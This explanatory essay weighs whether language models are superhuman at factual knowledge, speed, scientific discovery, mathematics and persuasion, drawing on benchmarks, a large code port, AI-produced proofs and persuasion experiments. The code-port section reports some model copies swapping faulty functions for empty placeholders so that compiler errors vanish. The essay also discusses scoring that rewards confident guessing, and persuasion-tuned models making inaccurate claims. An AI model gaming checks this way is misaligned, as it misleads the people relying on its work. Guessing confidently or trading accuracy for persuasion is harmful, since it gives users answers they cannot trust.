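People used the word "superhuman" loosely well before the current models. *Superhuman?*, an essay Mollick wrote for One Useful Thing when GPT-4 led the field, applies it to AI that is better than most people, or even most experts. The essay also reports that non-specialists score 35% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, while experts score about 90% in their own fields. People know a lot about one or two subjects and little about most others, so a model could beat every individual on the whole test without beating the best specialist in any subject.

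Rein and colleagues compared specialists with outsiders directly in GPQA, a science test they published in 2023. People who had PhDs in biology, physics or chemistry, or were working towards them, wrote multiple-choice questions with four options, so guessing would score 25% on average. Specialists in the same field answered about 65% correctly. Specialists from other fields answered 34% correctly, although they could search the web and spent an average of more than half an hour on each question.

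GPQA Diamond is a subset of 198 questions that specialists got right and most outsiders got wrong. Choosing questions this way raises the original specialists' scores, so a fairer figure is the roughly 70% scored by new specialists with PhDs whom OpenAI recruited in 2024. Google reported 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, and stronger models have appeared since.

No single person is likely to match that. A chemist who answered every chemistry question correctly and did as well as GPQA's outsiders in biology and physics would score 56% if the three fields counted equally. Even that figure is too high for the Diamond questions, on which outsiders did worse. A team with an excellent specialist from each field might well beat the model, so the claim holds for individuals but not necessarily for organised groups.

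Humanity's Last Exam, released in January 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, covers more than a hundred subjects. Nearly a thousand contributors wrote its 2,500 questions, and the organisers kept only those that leading models of the time failed to answer. This filter partly explains why the first models scored below 10%. Gemini 3.1 Pro has since scored 44.4% without tools. Nobody has measured how well people do on the whole exam, but an individual would probably get very few questions right, because most are obscure to anyone outside the relevant field.

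The exam also contains mistakes. In 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated that published evidence contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. The organisers' own estimate, after a review, was about 18%. Small differences between high scores may therefore mean little. Both exams use questions with short, settled answers, which test a model's knowledge better than its ability to use that knowledge.

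### How often do they make things up?

Most tests give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer, so a model that always guesses will score higher than one that admits ignorance. Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued in 2025 that this encourages developers to build models that state falsehoods confidently. They compared two OpenAI models on short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined the rest. The older model was slightly better by the usual scoring, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

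Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a 6,000-question test that penalises wrong answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 94.3% on GPQA Diamond, answered a little over half the questions correctly. On the rest, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining about half the time, compared with 88% for its predecessor. That is a large improvement, but it still answered roughly a fifth of all the questions wrongly. Wide knowledge is less useful when users can't tell which answers are invented.

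### Predicting the next word

By 2022, language models had surpassed people at the task they are trained on, predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in existing text. Shlegeris and colleagues (2022) ran two experiments with people. In one, participants guessed the next token. In the other, they judged which of two tokens was more likely to come next, which let the researchers estimate how much probability people gave to the actual next token. People did consistently worse than even fairly small models, such as the smallest version of GPT-3.

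People rarely practise this game, while the models were trained to do little else. The result is interesting mainly because those small models were poor at almost everything people wanted from them, including answering questions and writing code. A model can be superhuman at the task it was trained on and well below human level at tasks that seem closely related.

### How fast are they?

An average adult reads English non-fiction at about 240 words a minute and types at about 50. In *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, kiriz assumes that one copy of Anthropic's Claude writes about 150 tokens a second. At three quarters of a word per token, that is 6,750 words a minute, or 135 times human typing speed and 28 times human reading speed. Models read even faster than they write. Genewein and colleagues note that they can read several books in seconds, while a person needs about seven hours to read one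 100,000-word book.

These figures overstate the difference in useful work. Many models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so a short reply can take minutes. A person who sees the answer to an easy problem at a glance may well finish first.

Running many copies of a model multiplies the output. In principle, 64 copies writing 150 tokens a second each could produce 432,000 words a minute, about as much as 8,600 typists. But this only helps if the work can be divided and the copies don't interfere with each other.

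### The Bun port

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, July 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner used an early version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun, his widely used tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. He wanted to move its 535,496 lines of code from Zig to Rust, which automatically rejects many kinds of memory error. The port used 64 copies of the model at its peak and took 11 days in May 2026, an average of nearly 49,000 lines of the original code a day.

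Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to translating Zig into Rust. He tried the method on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest. The work used about 50 automated workflows. In a typical one, one copy of Claude wrote code, two others looked for faults in it and a fourth applied the corrections.

Within minutes, copies were interfering with each other's unsaved work, so Sumner banned the commands responsible. When the copies tried to compile the finished translation into a working program, they got about 16,000 errors. Some copies removed errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty placeholders, until Sumner changed the instructions. By 14 May, the new version had passed all of Bun's existing tests on all six platforms. Those tests make over a million individual checks.

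The copies produced 690 million tokens, an average of about 730 a second. By the same rough conversion, that matches the output of more than 600 people typing day and night. It is only about 8% of what 64 copies could have written at 150 tokens a second each. Sumner did not run 64 copies the whole time, and a single slow command could freeze the disk for minutes.

Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. At list prices the computing cost around $165,000. There are several reasons for caution:

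- Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, and the estimate of three engineers for a year is his own. Nobody ran a human team for comparison.
- Sumner watched the workflows for most of the 11 days and kept correcting them. kiriz attributes 88 of the saved changes to his own computer.
- The port introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. About 4% of the new code is in sections marked "unsafe", where Rust relaxes some of its checks.
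- The old code already specified what the program should do, and the test suite showed whether the new code did it.

Gergely concludes in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that a similar project would need a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely strong test suite and a willingness to spend heavily without knowing how well it will work. Willison (2026) found some outside evidence that the rewritten Bun is in use. He looked inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found the version number of a Bun release that had not yet come out, as Sumner's account would predict.

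The port is good evidence of superhuman throughput on a task that was easy to divide and check. It is much weaker evidence of a superhuman ability to design new software, because Sumner had already designed Bun and written its first version himself, in a year and without AI.

### Advantages that grow with computing power

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that digital systems have over brains, all of which increase with more or better computing:

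- **Input and output speed.** AI can take in and produce information at ever higher rates.
- **Internal processing speed.** More computing power lets it run each step faster, or more steps at once.
- **Memory.** It can hold far more in working memory and memorise large parts of the internet.
- **Independence from particular hardware.** A system can move to a faster or more efficient computer, perhaps even while running.
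- **Perfect copying.** Operators can duplicate a system along with everything in its memory, and pause, restore or restart the copies as needed.
- **Sharing experience.** Copies can exchange full records of what they have done, and similar copies can even share the adjustments that learning makes to their networks.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year, counting better hardware, higher spending and more efficient algorithms. People gain from faster computers too, but less directly. Current systems don't use every advantage on the list. In the Bun port, for example, the copies shared their findings by writing files for other copies to read, much as human colleagues do.

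High bandwidth may also be a disadvantage. Genewein and colleagues cite Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, who argues that people form deep models of the world and useful abstractions *because* they can take in and communicate so little. A machine that can store and transmit almost everything may have less need to form them. Training on human writing seems to pass on some human abstractions, but Genewein and colleagues think it is unclear whether that is enough.

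### Why have they made so few discoveries?

In a 2023 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, why models that had memorised so much had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He thought even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much medicine would notice when facts from different places pointed to a cure.

The information scientist Don Swanson found such a connection in 1986. One group of papers linked Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, to thick blood, and a separate group reported that fish oil makes blood thinner. He suggested fish oil as a treatment, which nobody had proposed in print before.

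Lawrence's argument is one explanation for why models haven't found more of these. In 2025, the essayist Gwern Branwen proposed another, which is that people keep thinking about ideas even when they aren't working on anything in particular, while a model does nothing until someone prompts it. He suggested having models constantly combine random pairs of ideas and discard the uninteresting results. If he is right, models already have the knowledge to find more, but nobody has paid to run the search.

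By 2026 companies were paying for a lot of searching. Outside mathematics, where AI companies have announced many results, the closest match to Patel's example is the search for new uses for existing drugs. Google's Co-Scientist system generates hypotheses, compares them with each other and keeps the best. It proposed existing drugs that slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in the laboratory, though this is far from showing that they can cure patients.

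Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude designed binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, with little human help beyond a detailed prompt. More than 20% of the designs worked across 15 targets, though the rate for individual targets ranged from zero to 90%. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, two outside firms made and tested the designs, and Anthropic put the typical success rate in the field at 10 to 15%. The binders are new molecules, but designing them is a well-defined problem that specialists already knew how to approach.

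### The disputed enzyme

The most prominent claim came in Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, published on 23 September 2026. Biologists first noticed CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, as an odd repeating pattern in DNA, and scientists later turned it into a tool for editing genes. Anthropic told about 950 Claude agents (copies of the model that can plan and use tools) to look for interesting new reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

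The agents searched for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for the enzyme and chose 20 for a closer look. Anthropic says this work would take an expert weeks or months. In viruses that infect bacteria, one agent noticed a row of short DNA repeats beside one of these genes and a gene for an unknown protein. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes that earlier studies had identified the enzyme. Anthropic's claimed discovery was that the repeats and the second protein belonged with it.

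Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who had recently finished his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research described the same system. According to Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026), he told the Turkish news agency Anadolu that both findings involved the same genes in the same viruses. He had used Claude heavily in that research, and Claude had access to parts of his project files and messages.

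Mestre gave two possible explanations in Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. The model might have been trained on information about his work, or the search might have relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than Anthropic's description suggested. He thought the second was more plausible and said he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work. Anthropic says it did not train the model on users' conversations, according to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*.

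Other scientists disagreed about how much the agents had achieved. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London, quoted in the same article, said the agents had judged for themselves what was interesting, which he called a real shift from being told to analyse a dataset. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the paper's six authors were senior molecular biologists, and said AI was better at finding a needle in a haystack than at imaginative breakthroughs. Nobody yet knows what the system does, nobody has shown that it can edit genes, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

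If the training data did contain Mestre's work, the agents may have discovered nothing. If it didn't, they found in 21 hours something unpublished that had taken a specialist much longer to find. That would be impressive, but it wouldn't fully answer Patel. He asked about connections between facts that a model had already learned, and the agents found this pattern by searching DNA records. Their knowledge of CRISPR probably helped them see why the repeats mattered, but the search depended at least as much on how fast they could process data. Financial Express' *Claude discovers new gene-editing tool in 21 hours* reports that they processed 210 million tokens. Reading that much ordinary English would take a person more than five years full-time.

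Language models already know about more subjects than any individual and can process more text. Patel's question is still mostly open outside mathematics, because the best examples so far come from searches in which experts chose where to look and laboratories had to test the results.

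## Are language models superhuman at mathematics?

Mathematics is the main exception to Patel's complaint, because models have answered questions that people had failed to answer for decades. But models aren't equally good at every kind of mathematical work. Contest problems have known solutions and a time limit. Research-style problems with known answers can take a specialist weeks. Open problems have no known solution. Mathematicians also have to decide which problems and theories are worth the effort.

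### Contest problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the best-known mathematics contest for school students. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems, and graders award up to seven points for each written proof, or 42 in total. In 2024 two Google DeepMind programs together scored 28, one point short of a gold medal. People first translated the problems into a formal language, and the programs took up to three days to solve some of them.

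In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google's Gemini each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Both scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold. They worked from the problems in ordinary English and within the students' time limit. The contest's own graders marked Google's answers, while three former medallists marked OpenAI's. Five students scored a perfect 42, so neither model matched the best contestants.

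Later models are much stronger, but an IMO score can't show that a model is superhuman. A perfect score would only tie the model with the students who got full marks, and the contestants are teenagers rather than the world's best mathematicians.

### Research problems with known answers

FrontierMath is a set of original math problems that the research institute Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians, with answers that a computer can check, such as a large number. Its hardest level, Tier 4, is meant to resemble real research. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 97.6%. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that Astra then solved the last problem that had defeated every AI, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning too easy to distinguish between the best models.

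The two scores come from different sets of problems. The original Tier 4 had 50 problems, and the corrected version that Epoch released in June 2026 has 43. The correction was part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Those errors explain little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been so faulty that no model could get credit for them, the two or three that the best model solved in 2025 would be only about a tenth of the remaining 29.

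Nobody has measured how well mathematicians do on all of Tier 4. The nearest comparison is a 2025 competition in which Epoch gave eight teams, about 40 people in all, four and a half hours to solve 23 easier FrontierMath problems. The average team solved 19%, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%, and the eight teams combined solved 35%. Models have improved so much since then that no individual is likely to match the best of them across so many fields. But, as with GPQA, a specialist may still match them on a single question, since whoever wrote a problem can presumably solve it. Epoch checks only the final answer, so a model can get credit even if its argument is faulty.

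### How a proof checker works

An open problem has no answer key, and a new proof may be too long for anyone to read quickly. Mathematicians increasingly rely on Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The author states the theorem in Lean, usually with definitions from Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics, and then writes the proof either step by step or with commands that generate the steps. A small core program, the kernel, checks that every step follows by fixed logical rules from axioms, definitions and results it has already checked, and Lean rejects the proof if any step doesn't.

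The proof assistant Lean checks a proof the same way whether a person or a model wrote it. A model can produce thousands of arguments that fail and keep the one that passes, so Lean is very useful for testing the work of an unreliable author.

But a proof can pass a formal checker and still prove the wrong statement. "Every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square" is true only because there are no such primes. If someone accidentally writes an impossible condition into a formal statement, a model can prove it just as easily, without solving the original problem. Lean's conventions can also cause mistakes. For example, if 2 and 3 are declared as natural numbers, which can't be negative, then 2 − 3 equals 0.

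A file can cheat in simpler ways too. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that an author can add an extra axiom, which assumes something instead of proving it, or use the command "sorry", which leaves a gap. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, posted four questions to ask about any proof that an AI writes in Lean, which Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises:

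- Does the formal statement match the ordinary one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the theorem as stated?
- Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

Software can largely settle the last three questions, but a person has to answer the first. Lean also can't check whether a theorem matters, or whether an accompanying paper makes the same argument as the code.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time, which is called a blowup, or singularity. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* describes four routes to the prize. Two require a proof that smooth flow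 lasts forever. The other two, known as statements C and D, require an example of a breakdown and allow an outside force to push the fluid.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a proof of C and D. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. The fluid forms a vortex that keeps getting narrower and faster, while its total energy stays finite. The proof doesn't cover a fluid with no outside force, so Genewein and colleagues describe it as a result about the "forced" problem.

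About 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model found the proof some 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it. OpenAI's researchers gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents, moved agents to this problem from other Millennium problems when it looked promising, and passed the most useful ideas between groups. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, said the computing cost several million dollars.

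The agents also built on a human strategy. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, with a technique that combines infinitely many well-behaved solutions, or layers, into one that blows up. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the combined force may not be smooth, so their result did not meet the prize conditions. The agents found a way to keep the combined force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote Clay's description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

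There is also a dispute about whether the agents benefited from other mathematicians' unpublished work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been using AI on closely related equations, and OpenAI started its effort after hearing rumours of their progress. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had benefited from drafts that the pair kept in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before it was public. In its announcement, OpenAI conceded that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products might have helped to improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI also said that an internal investigation found Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system.

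Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that it would take its time over the review. But in October Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean code and OpenAI's paper don't contain the same proof. Hansen, who led the work at Cambridge, still thinks the code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, Lean has checked only one of them, and mathematicians will have to check the one in the 166-page paper themselves.

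### The October manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. They include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to some computing problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians about the release, but the group didn't endorse the results.

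OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had ruined an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more. The three withdrawals may understate the error rate, because they reflect only the mistakes that OpenAI's own audit caught in the first day. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that 300 main results from the remaining 719 manuscripts were written in Lean. In mid-November, Buzzard noted that many of the October results had still not been through the full set of checks.

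Readers had trouble understanding the papers. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

The model evidently failed on most of what it tried, or at least produced nothing that OpenAI thought worth publishing. Success was also rare on Epoch's FrontierMath Erdős set, whose problems were not picked by an AI company. It has 68 unsolved problems of the kind that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős was famous for posing. A run with a fixed budget solved two of them, and all reported attempts together solved five. Nobody can therefore pick an open problem and expect a model to solve it. But the low success rate doesn't mean that models are worse than people,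 because a mathematician who solved five of these problems would have had an extraordinary career.

On 26 October, OpenAI also claimed to have proved the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions. The conjecture concerns how little space a needle can take up while turning to point in every direction. OpenAI claimed as well to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how slow some algorithms have to be. Genewein and colleagues call the disproof a "candidate" refutation and note that Claude has produced one too.

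The third claim concerned Yang–Mills theory, a set of equations that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Another Millennium problem asks for a proof that the theory is mathematically sound and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved only that the theory is sound. On 10 November a committee of five outside physicists convened by OpenAI said it was satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the committee checked that the Lean code stated the right problem and published the code, which is about a million lines long. It did not publish the 1,147-page written proof, which its members don't claim to fully understand.

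### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis was probably the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which for some inputs is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers. Complex numbers have two parts, so they can be drawn as points on a plane. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that every other zero lies on one vertical line, where the first part of *s* is exactly ½. If so, the prime numbers stray as little as possible from the standard estimate of how many there are. Computers had confirmed this for trillions of zeros, but there are infinitely many. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts claimed a weaker result, that no zero has a first part above 7/8.

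On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, with no ordinary paper. A day later the organisation that develops Lean and the one that supports Mathlib certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the two organisations used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

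The usual worry about the formal statement doesn't apply here, because Mathlib already contained one before Alpöge's proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it the year before in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Jason Rute had called for this kind of preparation in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), asking other users to work out how to specify target theorems before anyone claimed to have proved them.

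The certificate doesn't cover the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a broader version that Alpöge also says he has proved. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported in early December that Clay hadn't decided whether to award the prize. Clay's rules require a proof to have been in print for at least two years and to be generally accepted by mathematicians.

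Buckmaster and Alpöge also released a 79-page paper on 20 November claiming a Navier–Stokes blowup with no outside force. That would be a stronger result than OpenAI's, but nobody else can fully check it until the two release the numerical data that one key step depends on.

On the day the Riemann proof appeared, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft of a rival proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI. Brian Conrad, also at Stanford, had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

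### Have models passed the best mathematicians?

Alpöge comes close to calling Claude superhuman. He wrote that it "far outpaced" him near the end, and admits he isn't yet an expert in the parts it worked out. The speed of progress surprised other mathematicians. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* notes that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The new proof came only six months after OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved a fairly well-known problem for the first time, a conjecture by Erdős about distances between points.

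Everyone who proves a new theorem solves a problem that nobody else has solved, so doing that isn't enough to make a model superhuman. The models also did varying amounts of the work themselves. Alpöge chose the approach and guided Claude for months, so the Riemann proof is the work of a human–AI team. Edward Witten, who helped write the official Yang–Mills problem, points out that OpenAI's proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Witten thinks ten mathematicians like Balaban would have completed the proof by the 1990s.

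Other mathematicians object that a proof nobody understands is only part of what they wanted. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster*, James Maynard of Oxford is 98 or 99% sure that the Riemann proof is correct, but he had wanted to know *why* the hypothesis was true. Conrad thought it outrageous to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, though he agrees that proving a theorem no longer means understanding it.

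That objection is a good reason not to call models superhuman mathematicians, but they could still be superhuman at the narrower task of proving theorems. Given a large computing budget and Lean to catch mistakes, the best systems are very probably better than any individual at proving precisely stated theorems across many fields. No mathematician has produced anything like 300 formally checked results across so many subjects, and the Navier–Stokes proof suggests that the systems can also solve deep problems. The evidence that they surpass organised groups is weaker. Nobody has paid a few hundred specialists to spend a year on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach, so we don't know whether they would have found a proof too.

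### Choosing what to work on

People chose almost all the problems that the models worked on. Riemann, Erdős and Clay supplied the famous ones, and OpenAI posed the 4,000 behind the October manuscripts. Choosing a promising method matters as much as choosing a problem. Martínez-Zoroa developed his pencil-and-paper technique in his 2021 dissertation, when most people in the field were using computer simulations to look for blowups. Five years later, it was the basis of OpenAI's proof.

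There is no good test of this kind of judgement. Lean can't measure how important a conjecture is, and it can take decades to find out whether a new theory was worth developing. Mathematicians could rate research questions without knowing which came from models, but even experts often misjudge what will matter. So there is no evidence that models are superhuman at choosing problems, and little evidence that they match a good mathematician.

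The Riemann proof may eventually provide evidence of superhuman mathematical judgement. Tao said in March 2026 that mathematicians value the problem partly because they expect a solution to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. On a first look, he found that Alpöge's proof draws on a lot of existing theory, and nobody has yet worked out how much of the rest is new. Alpöge says the code is "full of garbage" and expects most of the argument to turn out to be unnecessary once someone finds a simpler route. If a model finds that route and other uses for it, the case for superhuman judgement will be much stronger.

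## Are language models superhuman at persuasion?

On 25 October 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" (quoted in University of Birmingham, *Super-persuasive AI*). *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop* (Lee, 2023) quoted one commentator who thought some AI had already reached that point and another who saw nothing superhuman about it.

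Others have guessed that AI would become superhuman at mathematics before persuasion. Persuading people has probably helped humans to survive and have children for as long as there have been societies, so evolution may have made us very good at it, while none of our distant ancestors needed to prove theorems. A model can also practise on millions of mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, whereas finding out whether somebody has really changed their mind can take months.

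"Persuasion" also covers several achievements. Getting someone to state a new opinion after a chat is easier than changing their opinion permanently, and a person who has changed their mind may still not give up any money or time. Winning someone's trust over months is another achievement. Researchers have tested AI against expert persuaders on stated opinions and small donations, and less cleanly on lasting opinions, but apparently not on winning trust.

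### Debates with ordinary people

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people took part in ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate.

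When GPT-4 had those personal details, the odds that a participant would agree more with the opposing side were 81% higher than with a human opponent who had no details. This means that GPT-4 did better about 64% of the time when the two were not equally persuasive. Without the details, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. The original paper also reported that personal details made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive than it was without them, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that claim because of a calculation error.

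*Scientists demonstrate that “AI’s superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality”* (Dolan, 2025) covered the experiment, but its headline uses "superhuman" loosely, because GPT-4's opponents were ordinary people recruited online, with no special skill at debating. Other early experiments were less favourable to AI. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 in which AI was on average about as persuasive as people, though the results varied widely.

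### What makes a chatbot persuasive?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger experiments on what makes models persuasive. Nearly 77,000 British adults talked for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants then rated their agreement on a 100-point scale. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, and did not test any human persuaders.

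The most effective instruction, to give people plenty of facts and evidence, shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Instructions to appeal to people's moral values or to use "deep canvassing", which relies on listening and asking about people's own experiences, worked less well than the simple instruction. Using personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

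Training also made the chatbots more persuasive. The researchers trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change the participant's mind, then had the chatbot send the highest-scoring of at least 12 candidates. This raised the effect of a small, freely available Llama model from about 6 points to 9, matching a far larger 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group that wants a persuasive chatbot therefore may not need the most powerful models.

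The settings that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training, about 30% of claims were inaccurate. But false claims don't seem to be why people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims without becoming more persuasive. The errors look more like a side effect of making so many claims.

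### Debate champions and canvassers

The strongest evidence for superhuman persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026). The paper reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, with nearly 7,000 people and 19,000 conversations. In three of them, participants rated a position on British policy from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

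The table gives the average shift that each group of people caused relative to the control group, and how much further AI moved opinions.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 of the best performers in a tournament of 1,154 online workers | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
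| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, and the best of them could win £1,000. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI and look up what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. After using it, they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more checkable claims, but their results improved too little to rule out chance.

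AI also won over more opponents. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% for the various human groups.

No individual's estimated effect was higher than the AI's. The best person, a coached debater, came within 4 points. But the researchers' statistical model implies that about one in 1,100 tournament-level performers would beat the AI. A country with 50 million adults might contain a few thousand people who could, although extrapolating that far from 87 people is risky. Hackenburg and colleagues add that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested. Under the strict definition, AI is probably superhuman at changing the stated opinions of paid strangers in short text conversations, but nobody has tested it against everyone who might be the best.

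### How much comes from speed and volume?

The AI systems wrote 294 words per message and replied in less than a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages of roughly human length at human speed, it tied with the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

Making more claims predicted success for people too. Across the 13 groups and models, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and AI and people did not differ significantly once the researchers controlled for this. In most of their conversations, the human persuaders reported relying mainly on stories, shared values or careful listening, but these conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied on facts.

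Per word, then, the AI was about as persuasive as a well-prepared champion, and it won by producing many more words. This partly supports the evolutionary argument, since AI had no clear advantage at the kind of conversation people evolved to have. But speed counts as part of an ability. Deep Blue is considered better at chess than Kasparov, even though it would have lost if it had searched only three positions a second.

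Some of the AI's advantage may depend on the study's set-up. The human persuaders couldn't paste in text or start typing while they waited for a reply, so a campaign with a library of prepared answers might do better. The AI's advantage might also shrink in spoken conversation, where it would have to talk slowly enough for the listener to follow. Canvassers usually work face to face, so they may have been less persuasive in text than they are in person.

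Participants were also bad at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relationship with whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

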